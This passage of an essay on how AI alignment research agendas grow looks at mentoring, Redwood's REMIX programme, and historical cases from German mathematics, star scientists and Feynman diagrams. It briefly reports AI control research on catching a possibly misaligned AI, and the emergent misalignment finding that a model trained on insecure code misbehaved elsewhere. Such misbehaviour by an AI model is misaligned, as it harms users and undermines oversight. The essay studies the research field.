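Mentors are only one possible reason for the growth. Nanda's grokking paper drew heavily on a framework and techniques that Anthropic's researchers had already published, and anyone could use those without a mentor. Companies were also hiring. In January, Olah and colleagues wrote in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that their team had grown and could take on more. Three months later, the team named management capacity as a likely limit.

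Goodfire and Transluce, which both started in 2024, had about 44 people between them a year later, more than a third of the roughly 120 in interpretability groups. They can't have trained most of those people from scratch in a year, so they must have hired people who already had useful skills. Some had probably learned from mentors such as Nanda and others had come from ordinary machine learning.

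Interpretability grew much less within MATS. According to MATS's *Summer 2023* page, about a fifth of that cohort's projects were on mechanistic interpretability, which would be about 12 of the 60 fellows if projects were equal in size. In winter 2024-25, 23% of fellows worked on interpretability, and the share could have been higher, because MATS turned away most prospective interpretability mentors.

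Some of the growth has also moved away from the original question. The survey lists Nanda under five interpretability agendas, but not under reverse engineering or sparse coding. In 2025 he argued for "pragmatic" interpretability, which means using simple tools on specific safety problems and giving up on reverse-engineering a whole network. A junior researcher who follows him increases the number of people in interpretability but doesn't add to the work that Olah started.

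### Redwood's experiment with a large group

In the winter of 2022-23, Redwood Research tried to expand interpretability research through the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), which it described as a month-long programme in which a large group would apply one method in parallel. It hoped to produce useful findings, find people to hire, and practise running a big collaborative project in case alignment ever needed one.

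Redwood thought that the lack of a clear standard of evidence had made interpretability work hard to divide among researchers. A junior researcher could propose an explanation of a model's behaviour, but a senior one had to decide whether to believe it. Redwood had developed a test called causal scrubbing, which derives experiments from the explanation.

Suppose a junior researcher claims that one part of a language model carries information only about whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The test replaces that part's activity on "The dog" with its activity on "The teacher", which is also singular. If the claim is right, the model should predict the next word about as well as before. If its predictions get much worse, that part was carrying other information, so the claim is wrong. A claim that passes the test could still be wrong.

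In terms of the formula for J, Redwood was trying to raise P, the number of separate pieces of work, and to lower m, the mentor hours each junior needs. It also wrote software that made complicated experiments quick to set up, and gave participants a week of training. Money was probably not the obstacle at first, since Redwood had received about $21 million from two funders. (A further $6.6 million from the FTX Future Fund never arrived.)

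*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* came partly from REMIX, a programme designed to put more people to work on this kind of research. Its authors wrote that the work would not have been possible without REMIX's support, and a participant had worked on an earlier prototype there. The resulting software automates part of the search for the components behind a given behaviour, which researchers had mostly done by hand, so the search needs fewer people.

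However, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recall in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* that Redwood's leaders were losing confidence in interpretability before REMIX began. They had used causal scrubbing to test existing explanations of models' behaviour, and the scores were much worse than expected. During a week's break in the programme, Shlegeris wondered whether the whole approach was worth so much effort. He now thinks Redwood should not have done interpretability at all.

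Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, tried to find out how small language models choose between "is" and "was". He studied this behaviour because it mattered a lot to the models' performance, whereas most researchers picked behaviours that looked easy to explain. He found a great many small rules that adjusted one another, and no simple way to write them down. When Redwood advertised REMIX, Shlegeris had warned that the behaviours it had explained so far were probably unusually simple.

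Kidd, by contrast, blamed Redwood's shrinking partly on a lack of research managers. Both explanations may be true, since leaders who doubt an agenda have less reason to look for people to manage it. But if Shlegeris and Greenblatt are right about their own motives, more managers would not have kept Redwood working on interpretability. The formula for J does not account for whether an agenda's leaders still believe in it.

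### How the standard of proof changes the amount of work

Other researchers saw similar results and carried on. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda discusses the field's prospects with sceptics, including people from Redwood. Much of their disagreement is over how complete an explanation has to be.

One way to measure this is to replace part of a model with a simplified version that does only what the explanation describes. The explanation scores 0% if the model then performs no better than when that part always gives its average output, and 100% if the model performs as well as it did originally.

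Conmy, McDougall and Cody Rushing had used this approach on one attention head, a small component of an old language model called GPT-2 Small. They thought the head mainly stopped the model from wrongly repeating earlier words. This explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect when they counted everything resembling that behaviour, but only 30% to 40% when they used a more specific version.

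The sceptics thought that explanations of large models should account for about 99% of the models' performance. Even GPT-2 Small gets most of the way to GPT-4's performance, because so much of predicting text is simple. An explanation that leaves out 2% could miss everything that makes GPT-4 better than GPT-3.5, which may include whatever makes it dangerous. Nanda replied that the important differences probably lie in a few crucial places, and said he would be notably less optimistic if interpretability really needed 99%.

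How much of a model component's effect an explanation must cover has a large effect on how many juniors the agenda can use. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. If a pair of fellows can explain half of one head's effect in 12 weeks, and half is enough, there is work for 144 pairs. If they must explain 99%, perhaps no pair can finish, and someone must first invent a better method. Nanda and Redwood's leaders could look at the same model and reasonably disagree about whether the agenda was short of mentors or short of work worth giving to juniors.

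### AI control, with the same leaders

Redwood's next agenda started with far fewer people. For years, Shlegeris had given talks on what an AI company should do if it had to build very powerful AI immediately. In a 2023 meeting, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked him and Greenblatt the same question. Greenblatt spent two weeks on it, then about two months. He noticed that nearly all the methods that seemed promising either stopped an AI from doing something harmful or caught it doing so, and that they could work even if the AI was misaligned.

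Shlegeris and Greenblatt say this idea became AI control. They then needed about a month to find a good experimental setup. The whole project took about four months, with an average of two or three people working on it. They split some of the work, with Greenblatt testing safety measures in one setting while Shlegeris built another, which Greenblatt then adopted. But Greenblatt thinks the project went quickly mainly because so few people were in charge, and that larger projects often stall while people wait for one another.

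About a year later, in winter 2024-25, oversight and control was the largest track at MATS, with 11 mentors. By the end of 2025, UK government researchers had released ControlArena, shared software for control experiments, and people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were working on control too.

A year is too short to train 11 senior mentors from scratch, so most must have come from related work, including oversight, which is part of the same track. This fits the view that the structure of a problem determines how fast an agenda grows. Two or three people spent months finding a clear way to state the problem, and then many others could work on it.

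Redwood's interpretability and control agendas had roughly the same senior people, but these leaders had less success expanding interpretability with a large group than they later had starting control with a small one. However, they had more experience by then, and much of control's growth happened at other organisations. MATS also wanted more work on control, which may have helped it grow.

### Four agendas that depend on few people

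Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematics that Sumio Watanabe developed to describe how complicated models learn. Many different settings of a neural network's weights produce the same behaviour, and the theory links the amount of this freedom to how well the network generalises. It also suggests that training can pass through distinct stages separated by sudden changes, which researchers can look for in real networks.

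Daniel Murfet, a mathematician in Melbourne, was an early senior figure in applying this theory to alignment. Timaeus, a research group that Jesse Hoogland co-founded in 2023, turned it into a programme of experiments called developmental interpretability. Hoogland trained as a MATS fellow before helping to lead this agenda and create jobs on it. Timaeus had about eight people in 2025.

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is smaller and more purely mathematical. One of its main ideas, infra-Bayesianism, describes how an agent should reason when the world is too complicated for it to assign a precise probability to everything. The survey names two researchers besides Kosoy, Gergely Szücs and someone who writes as Diffractor. It also lists 2025 work by Brittany Gelb and by Marcus Ogren without Kosoy as a co-author, so some newcomers can evidently contribute under their own names. That is an important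 step towards becoming mentors, but Kosoy is still the agenda's only clear senior figure.

Four funders support Kosoy's agenda, including Coefficient Giving and the UK's AI Security Institute. The agenda has more funders than researchers, so funders don't seem to have ignored it, though their grants may be small. Kosoy found a researcher through MATS and got them hired, which suggests that access to suitable people was at least part of the difficulty.

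The Alignment Research Center mainly aims to explain a network's behaviour formally enough to predict things that ordinary testing would miss. If a network does something dangerous on one input in a billion, a test on a million inputs will almost certainly miss it, but an explanation of how the network works might still show how often it happens. Paul Christiano founded the Center in 2021 and left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government. Jacob Hilton, who already worked there, took over.

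The Center remained very small, with about four people in 2025. A shortage of mentors probably doesn't explain this, because several of its researchers mentor MATS fellows. Slow results are a better explanation. Shlegeris recalls that people at Redwood once thought the Center might make enough progress within a couple of months to give them a good solution to alignment as they then understood it, but this didn't happen. David Matolcsi has since written a critique of the Center's agenda, and the survey also lists him as the critic of Kosoy's agenda. People who know enough mathematics to become mentors on such agendas are also well placed to find reasons to leave them.

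Agent foundations lost its largest employer in 2024, when MIRI wound down its technical research and turned to advocacy because it had concluded that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Until then, about ten people at MIRI had worked on agent foundations. Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly at MIRI, were still publishing in 2025. The agenda lost salaries and an institution because of MIRI's change in strategy, but it kept some of its senior people.

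A newer group, Dovetail, has started to rebuild some of that capacity. Its leader, Alex Altair, put its size at two full-time equivalents, averaged over the year, in a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024). In 2025 it had about five people and had run its own fellowship. Altair titled one of his posts "Agent foundations: not really math, not really science". If he is right, no university department produces people ready to do the work, and juniors have to learn more of it from the few people already doing it.

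These theoretical agendas also share many of the same people. The survey lists Demski under agent foundations and as the only name under tiling agents, and it lists Eisenstat under agent foundations and natural abstractions. If Demski stopped working, two agendas would lose a senior figure.

### Two mathematical agendas compared

Junior researchers in both singular learning theory and the learning-theoretic agenda have to learn difficult mathematics that few people in alignment know. The two agendas differ in how many people can teach it.

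| | Singular learning theory | Learning-theoretic agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers the survey names | 5 | 3 |
| Estimated full-time equivalents | 10–50 (for developmental interpretability) | 3 |
| Funders the survey names | 3 | 4 |
| Papers and posts in 2025 that clearly use the theory | at least 5 | at least 4 |

The difference in size between the two agendas is weaker evidence that mentors matter than it first seems. The agenda with more senior people is at least three times as large by the estimate of 10 to 50 people, but that estimate covers everyone who studies how structure forms during training, including people who never use singular learning theory. Timaeus's eight people are a fairer comparison with Kosoy's three, although that count leaves out Murfet's students and others who use the theory elsewhere.

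In the survey's entry for developmental interpretability, only five titles clearly refer to singular learning theory or its central quantities, compared with four pieces of work on Kosoy's agenda. This count understates the output of singular learning theory, since its researchers also publish under other headings. The survey names Murfet and Hoogland again under data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour to particular training examples. George Wang, named under developmental interpretability, led a paper listed under the geometry of networks' internal representations.

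That spread suggests a different explanation for the gap in size. Someone who has learned singular learning theory can get a result from an experiment on a small language model within weeks, and the result may interest people in a much larger field. Timaeus can therefore recruit programmers as well as mathematicians. Newcomers also had a textbook, because Watanabe had worked out much of the basic theory before anyone applied it to alignment. Kosoy and her colleagues have had to develop their own theory as they go.

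If Kosoy gained a second mentor, her agenda might grow from three people to five or six. It would probably need a different kind of work, such as experiments that newcomers could run and check, to reach the size of developmental interpretability.

### Interpretability before and after a second mentor

Nanda's move into mentoring is the closest example among these agendas of a second mentor joining an existing one. Before 2022, Olah was the best-known senior person in mechanistic interpretability, and working on his team was an obvious way to learn from him. Over the next three years, Nanda mentored 50 people, most of whom Olah could not have taken on while running his own team.

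Nanda's mentoring has helped train researchers, but its effect on the agenda's size is harder to judge. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and brought many more people and much more money into AI safety. REMIX took place that same winter, so ambitious newcomers already had another way in. Nanda chooses people who can work fairly independently, and some of his 50 mentees would surely have found their way into interpretability without him.

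Agent foundations gives a rough idea of what would have happened without a mentor like Nanda. It went through the same surge of public interest in AI, and its juniors could apply to many of the same fellowships, but it gained no mentor who took on people at Nanda's rate, and it stayed small. It also had no companies competing to hire its trainees and no software that a newcomer could learn in a month, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the missing mentor.

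A closer comparison would be between two interpretability methods that needed similar tools and skills, where only one had gained a mentor. The agenda's growth within MATS can't provide that comparison, because MATS decided how many interpretability fellows to take.

### Whether mentors or popularity came first

An agenda can also have many mentors because it grew. Senior researchers choose where to work partly based on where progress is fastest, and juniors who join a popular agenda may later become mentors on it.

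In an illustrative example, two agendas each start with one mentor and three juniors. One of them publishes a striking result. Eight more juniors join it in the first year, with very little supervision, and three experienced researchers move over from other agendas in the second. The popular agenda now has 4 mentors and 11 juniors, while the other still has 1 and 3. The new juniors arrived before the new mentors, but someone who saw only the final numbers would find about three juniors per mentor on both agendas and might conclude that each new mentor had made room for about three juniors.

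Emergent misalignment seems to have grown in roughly this way. Early in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code also made it misbehave in unrelated conversations. By the end of the year, the survey estimated that 10 to 50 people were working on this effect, and listed 17 papers and posts. Even if it took only a year to train a mentor, none of those people could have finished training under someone who had specialised in emergent misalignment.

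Their mentors were researchers already senior in related areas, such as Owain Evans, whose group made the original discovery. Experience in those areas was evidently enough, because the effect was easy to reproduce. Edward Turner and colleagues soon published small models that showed it clearly, so newcomers could start from those. Mentors for an agenda like this can come from across the field, whereas Kosoy's agenda needs mentors who know its mathematics.

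The order in which people joined an agenda is therefore more informative than the totals. If mentors joined first and juniors followed within a year, mentor time may well have been limiting the agenda's growth. If juniors joined first, something else attracted them, although a shortage of mentors could still have slowed the agenda later.

Comparing more agendas would help only up to a point. If mentors make no difference, the agenda with more mentors still has an even chance of being the larger of two. With five agendas, the chance that the rankings by number of mentors and by size match exactly by luck is only 1 in 120. A perfect match would therefore be good evidence that mentors and growth go together, but it wouldn't show whether the mentors attracted the juniors or the juniors attracted the mentors.

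Christiano's departure for government may be the closest example of a mentor leaving for reasons that had little to do with an agenda's prospects, since the government wanted someone to work on AI safety regardless of how the Center's theory was going. The Center kept publishing and mentoring after he left, which suggests that its knowledge did not depend entirely on its founder. But its work had been going more slowly than people once hoped, which may have made the government job more attractive.

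## What other sciences show about senior researchers

When a mentor leaves an alignment agenda and the agenda slows, outsiders can rarely tell whether the departure caused the slowdown or resulted from it. Cause and effect are easier to separate in some older sciences, which lost senior researchers for reasons unrelated to how promising their fields were. The Nazi government began dismissing professors in 1933 because of their ancestry or politics, and some eminent scientists have died suddenly in mid-career. The changes that followed these losses were probably due to them.

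### Students who lost their professors

Comparing the students of good and bad supervisors can exaggerate how much supervision helps. In *Fast Track or Failure*, Van Ours and Ridder studied economics PhD students at three Dutch universities and found that those with more productive supervisors were more likely to finish. This seemed to be because productive supervisors attracted and chose better students. Nanda's fellows were also carefully selected, which could explain their success.

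*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) avoided much of this problem by using the Nazi dismissals. In 1933 and 1934, German universities lost 41 of their 224 mathematics professors, or 18%. Those who had to leave were younger than their colleagues and about four times as productive, judging by citations of their papers. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians and Berlin lost 5 of 13, but 15 of the 33 departments lost nobody.

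Most of these professors left the country at once, so they couldn't keep supervising students unofficially. Replacing them often took years, partly because the states didn't want to pay both a pension to the old professor and a salary to the new one. Waldinger followed the 690 people who took a mathematics PhD in Germany between 1923 and 1938, and compared how students' prospects changed in departments that lost professors and in those that didn't. The table shows the estimated effect of raising the quality of a department's professors by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much departments differ.

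| Outcome | All students | Effect of better professors |
|---|---|---|
| Published the dissertation in a top journal | 24% | +13 percentage points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 percentage points |
| Had any citations in their lifetime | 30% | +16 percentage points |
| Average lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

These are large effects. If professors' quality fell by the same amount, an average student's chance of becoming a professor would drop from 19% to about 9%. If the share of juniors who become mentors fell by the same proportion, the number of mentors would stop growing in the starting case of the growth formula.

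Students might have suffered because their remaining professors were worse or because there were fewer of them. Waldinger could separate these explanations because some departments lost their weaker members. Kiel lost two of its five mathematicians and Cologne two of six, which raised the average quality of the mathematicians in each department. According to Times Higher Education, Waldinger ruled out the idea that having fewer professors per student alone explained the harm.

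If so, adding ordinary mentors to an agenda may do little for its juniors, while losing the best one could do a lot of harm. But Waldinger's ratio of students to professors is a poor measure of supervision, because it includes all of a department's mathematics students, and only about 8% of mathematics students took a PhD. A professor whose lectures were twice as full may have had no more doctoral students than before, so the result doesn't show that a mentor can take on twice as many juniors without harm.

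Students also changed universities often, and some of the best may have avoided departments that had lost professors after 1933, which would make the estimated effect too large. Waldinger controlled for students' sex and nationality and, in some versions of the analysis, their father's occupation, but these are weak indicators of ability.

Established professors coped much better than students. *Peer Effects in Science*, which uses the same dismissals, reports that the quality of a professor's local colleagues did not affect the professor's output, although the quality of their co-authors did. Young researchers don't yet have a professional network outside their university, so they depend more on whoever is nearby.

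Alignment fellows are in a similar position, since most arrive with few contacts, but they can change mentors more easily than doctoral students can. That helps a fellow in AI control, where many other mentors could take over supervising the project. It helps much less on an agenda with one expert, because the other mentors don't know the work.

*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compared how German departments were affected by losing scientists and by wartime bombing of their buildings and equipment. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect was still there in 1980. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and departments had recovered by 1961. An important reason the loss of scientists did lasting damage was that departments that had lost good scientists went on to hire weaker ones.

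A small alignment agenda could have the same difficulty, because the person best able to choose a new mentor is often the one who has just left. Money for salaries wouldn't solve this, though funding would help an agenda that needed computing. Waldinger cautioned in a summary for the London School of Economics that science now relies much more on expensive equipment, so people may matter less relative to it than they did in the 1930s. That caution applies more to experiments on large language models than to agent foundations.

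### What a star's co-authors lost

In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) studied what happens to scientists' colleagues when an eminent scientist dies suddenly. From 248 eminent life scientists in the United States who had died while still doing research, they selected the 112 whose colleagues could not have seen the death coming. These scientists had died at an average age of 57. They then tracked the scientists' 5,267 co-authors at American medical schools, and matched nearly all of them with similar scientists whose own eminent co-author was still alive.

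After the star died, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, counting papers in leading journals more heavily, and it didn't recover. The fall took three or four years to become clear, perhaps because the co-authors took that long to use up the star's last ideas or to reach their next grant application.

A star might have helped co-authors by giving them ideas or by giving them access to funding and other scientists. If access had been the main benefit, co-authors' output should have fallen most when the star had sat on the committees that award government grants, or had linked many scientists who didn't otherwise work together. Azoulay and colleagues found no clear sign of either pattern. Output fell most among co-authors working on topics close to the star's, by roughly a further 12%. Working in the same institution as the star made no clear difference.

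On average, the collaborators' last joint paper with the star was already nine years old when the star died, and the closest collaborators lost only slightly more than casual ones, so the loss wasn't mainly of help on current projects either. All this suggests that senior researchers can be useful to people they hardly ever meet, and hours of mentoring don't measure that.

The result is harder to apply to junior researchers. These co-authors already had faculty posts, so unlike alignment fellows they didn't need a recommendation to get a first job. About 8% of them had trained under the star, and they lost no more than the others. But Azoulay and colleagues had data only on trainees who became faculty, and they excluded those who had finished training less than five years before the star's death. Anyone who left research because a mentor died is missing from the data.

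### Outsiders who arrived after a death

Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, found that a star scientist's field didn't shrink after the star died, although a drop in co-authors' output might suggest it would. They studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. For each paper a star had led in the last five years of life, they used software to gather papers with similar titles, abstracts and subject keywords. This gave 3,076 narrow subfields, which they compared with about 31,000 others built around similar papers by living stars.

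After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. The co-authors had written about 11% of the papers before the death, so in a subfield with 100 papers, their output would fall from 11 to about 9 and everyone else's would rise from 89 to about 97. The total would rise slightly, but the estimated increase is small enough to be due to chance.

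The two studies fit together because one follows people and the other follows topics. A co-author who publishes less, or moves to a different question, leaves room that someone else can fill. The co-authors seem to have done both, since their papers on the star's topics fell by much more than their total output did. (The two samples of stars differ, so this comparison is rough.)

The newcomers were mostly scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They took up its central questions, but they drew on more recent ideas and rarely built on the star's papers. Their papers were especially likely to become highly cited. But they didn't publish more overall, so much of the subfield's gain came from other areas. The gain was also small in absolute terms. An average subfield had about 3.3 papers a year by people who had never written with the star, so an 8.6% increase is one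 extra paper every three and a half years.

Hardly any of the stars could have kept outsiders away directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 had sat on government grant panels, and another three had edited journals. Outsiders mainly arrived after the most accomplished stars died, so Azoulay and colleagues think these outsiders hadn't wanted to challenge such a prominent figure. Fewer outsiders seem to have come when the star's co-authors had influence over grants or journals, but these differences were often too small to be sure of.

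Senior people in alignment may have more direct control than those stars did, since they help choose MATS's mentors and fellows. An established mentor could therefore discourage rival approaches by voting against them as well as by being admired.

However, outsiders can fill a gap only if there are enough of them. American medical schools have more than 200,000 faculty members, while AI safety has a few thousand researchers. People from nearby areas could soon fill a gap in emergent misalignment, but few could replace Kosoy on the learning-theoretic agenda. Azoulay and colleagues also accept that a very young field may benefit from gatekeepers, because people make progress faster when they share assumptions and methods. They doubt that their results apply to subjects where people work alone or in very small groups, as many alignment theorists do.

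Studies of professors and of star scientists have led to nearly opposite advice. Waldinger told Times Higher Education that the best way to produce excellent researchers is large PhD programmes at a few very good universities. Azoulay and colleagues see more reason to help less established researchers, for example by limiting the funding that one laboratory can receive. In alignment, Waldinger's advice would put most fellows under a few outstanding mentors, while the equivalent of the funding limit would be a cap on the number of fellows per mentor.

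Waldinger's approach makes sense for an agenda that already has a good question and needs skilled people to work on it. It is riskier for alignment as a whole, because researchers still disagree about which problems matter, and students of the same few mentors would probably adopt the same view.

### How Feynman diagrams spread

Feynman diagrams are an example of a method that spread from a few people to a whole field. They help physicists organise calculations of how particles interact, which can have nearly a thousand terms. Richard Feynman invented them, and in the late 1940s Freeman Dyson showed how to use them systematically.

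David Kaiser, a historian of physics, reconstructed who taught whom to use Feynman diagrams. He then worked with epidemic modellers on *The power of a good idea* (Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues, 2005). They went through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union page by page, counting authors who used the diagrams.

In the early years, physicists nearly always learned the method through personal contact, from an informal teacher or other users. More than 80% of early users in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they started, and older physicists mostly didn't retrain.

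The simplest model treats the method as an infection:

dI/dt = β·S·I/N − (γ + μ)·I

I is the number of users, S is the number of people who could still learn the method, and N is the size of the whole community. β is the number of people each user would win over in a year if everyone else could still learn it. Users lose interest at the rate γ and leave the field at the rate μ. Dividing β by γ + μ gives R₀, the number of people a typical user would win over in total. The estimates in the table are averages over many sets of values that fit the data.

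| | New users per user per year (β) | Time to win over one person | New users in all (R₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.66 | 18 months | 6.8 |
| Japan | 2.26 | 5 months | 17 |
| Soviet Union | 1.26 | 10 months | 6.1 |

The values of R₀ are much less certain than those of β because they depend on how long people keep using the method. That may be decades, and the American and Japanese data cover only six years. For Japan, the single best fit gives an R₀ of about 50 instead of 17.

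In a second version of the model, people spend time in training before they publish with the method. Bettencourt and colleagues allowed training to last from two months to five years. For the United States, adding training cut the model's average error from 2.8 authors to 2.0, and adding sceptics, who turn others against the method, cut it to 1.5. For the Soviet Union, the changes made almost no difference. A model with more adjustable numbers usually fits better anyway, so this is only weak evidence that training time slowed the spread.

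The models also can't show that physicists needed personal contact, because the models are built on that assumption. Kaiser's reconstruction is better evidence, and so is the difference between countries. The diagrams were just as useful in Moscow as in Princeton, but Soviet physicists took them up later because the Cold War had cut them off from colleagues in the West. Japanese physicists adopted them fastest. They had already developed similar methods and had new institutions for sharing news of foreign research.

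Senior physicists sometimes slowed the spread of Feynman diagrams. J. Robert Oppenheimer blocked Freeman Dyson's efforts to recruit users at the Institute for Advanced Study for several weeks, until another senior physicist, Hans Bethe, intervened. Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his Moscow seminar and told one interested student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

Teachers may not have been the main shortage in the Soviet Union. The model suggests that only one or two people there were ready to learn the method in 1952, compared with nearly 100 in the United States in 1949. Most of the later users would have come from the 30 or so people who entered the field each year. In that case, a visiting expert in 1952 would have had almost nobody to teach. (The model infers these numbers from the shape of the growth curve, since nobody counted the people who were ready to learn.)

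An American user won over another user about every 18 months, whereas a mentor in the growth formula's starting case takes about five years to produce another mentor. An alignment agenda can probably gain capable users of its tools much faster than it gains senior mentors.

The need for personal contact also fades. By the later 1950s, physicists could learn the diagrams from textbooks. Interpretability reached a similar stage within a few years, with the ARENA course and shared software. AI assistants now make written material easier to learn from, though they help much less with a method that its inventors haven't written down.

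### One mathematician and two fields

A senior researcher can also shrink a field by making such fast progress that others avoid it. In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston says this happened with foliations, which divide a space into layers. The subject was popular when he took it up as a graduate student, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising one another to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Students stopped choosing the subject, and he soon moved on too.

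Thurston didn't think the subject had run out of problems. According to *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019), he had called for more work on it in a 1976 paper that people later blamed for killing the field. Gaël Meigniez has since obtained unexpected results by returning to Thurston's ideas. So the mistaken belief that no work was left was enough to keep people out.

Thurston gave two reasons for the exodus. His papers relied on background knowledge that nobody had written down in one place, so the subject was very hard to enter. He had also assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for proving things. He proved the main theorems so quickly that they had less chance to do either.

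AI could have a similar effect on an alignment agenda. If it settles the best-known questions faster than anyone can explain the answers, junior researchers may decide there is nothing left for them to do, even if many good questions remain.

Thurston worked differently in his next field, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces. He wrote notes for a graduate course, and soon about 1,200 people around the world were receiving a new instalment every couple of months. Many of them formed seminars to study the notes. He explained how he thought about the subject but was slow to publish proofs of everything he knew, which left theorems for other people to prove. They found new proofs of his main result, and some of these led to further mathematics. The field was thriving when he wrote about this work in the 1990s.

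The notes saved a lot of mentoring time. If each instalment took Thurston 40 hours and he sent one every eight weeks, he spent 5 hours a week on them, which would be enough to guide only three juniors for 1.5 hours each a week. But his readers had to put in many hours of their own. Seminar groups wrote to him that they had spent three weeks working out the details of a single section.

Notes couldn't replace conversation entirely. At a workshop in 1980, Thurston could explain some parts of his proof to topologists in two minutes, but specialists in analysis needed an hour's lecture first, and for other parts the reverse was true. An AI assistant might now do much of this translation for each reader, provided that someone has put the ideas into words. At first, much of the background needed to understand Thurston's proof existed only in his head.

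This is one man's account of his own career, and the two fields differed in more than how he wrote about them. He was better known by the time he worked on the second, and it drew on many more areas of mathematics, so more people had a reason to follow it. Still, his account suggests that the leader of a small agenda could, with little effort, try publishing half-finished ideas and leaving some of the good problems to other people.

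Handing over a research direction may be hardest for a leader who is the only senior person on an agenda. Thurston regretted becoming somewhat disengaged from his second field and doing too little for the careers of the people in it. But he thought some disengagement was almost inevitable, because a mentor who really hands over a direction has to stop thinking hard about it. An agenda with several senior people can continue when one of them steps back, but one with a single leader may lose its best researcher on the question before anyone else is ready to take over.
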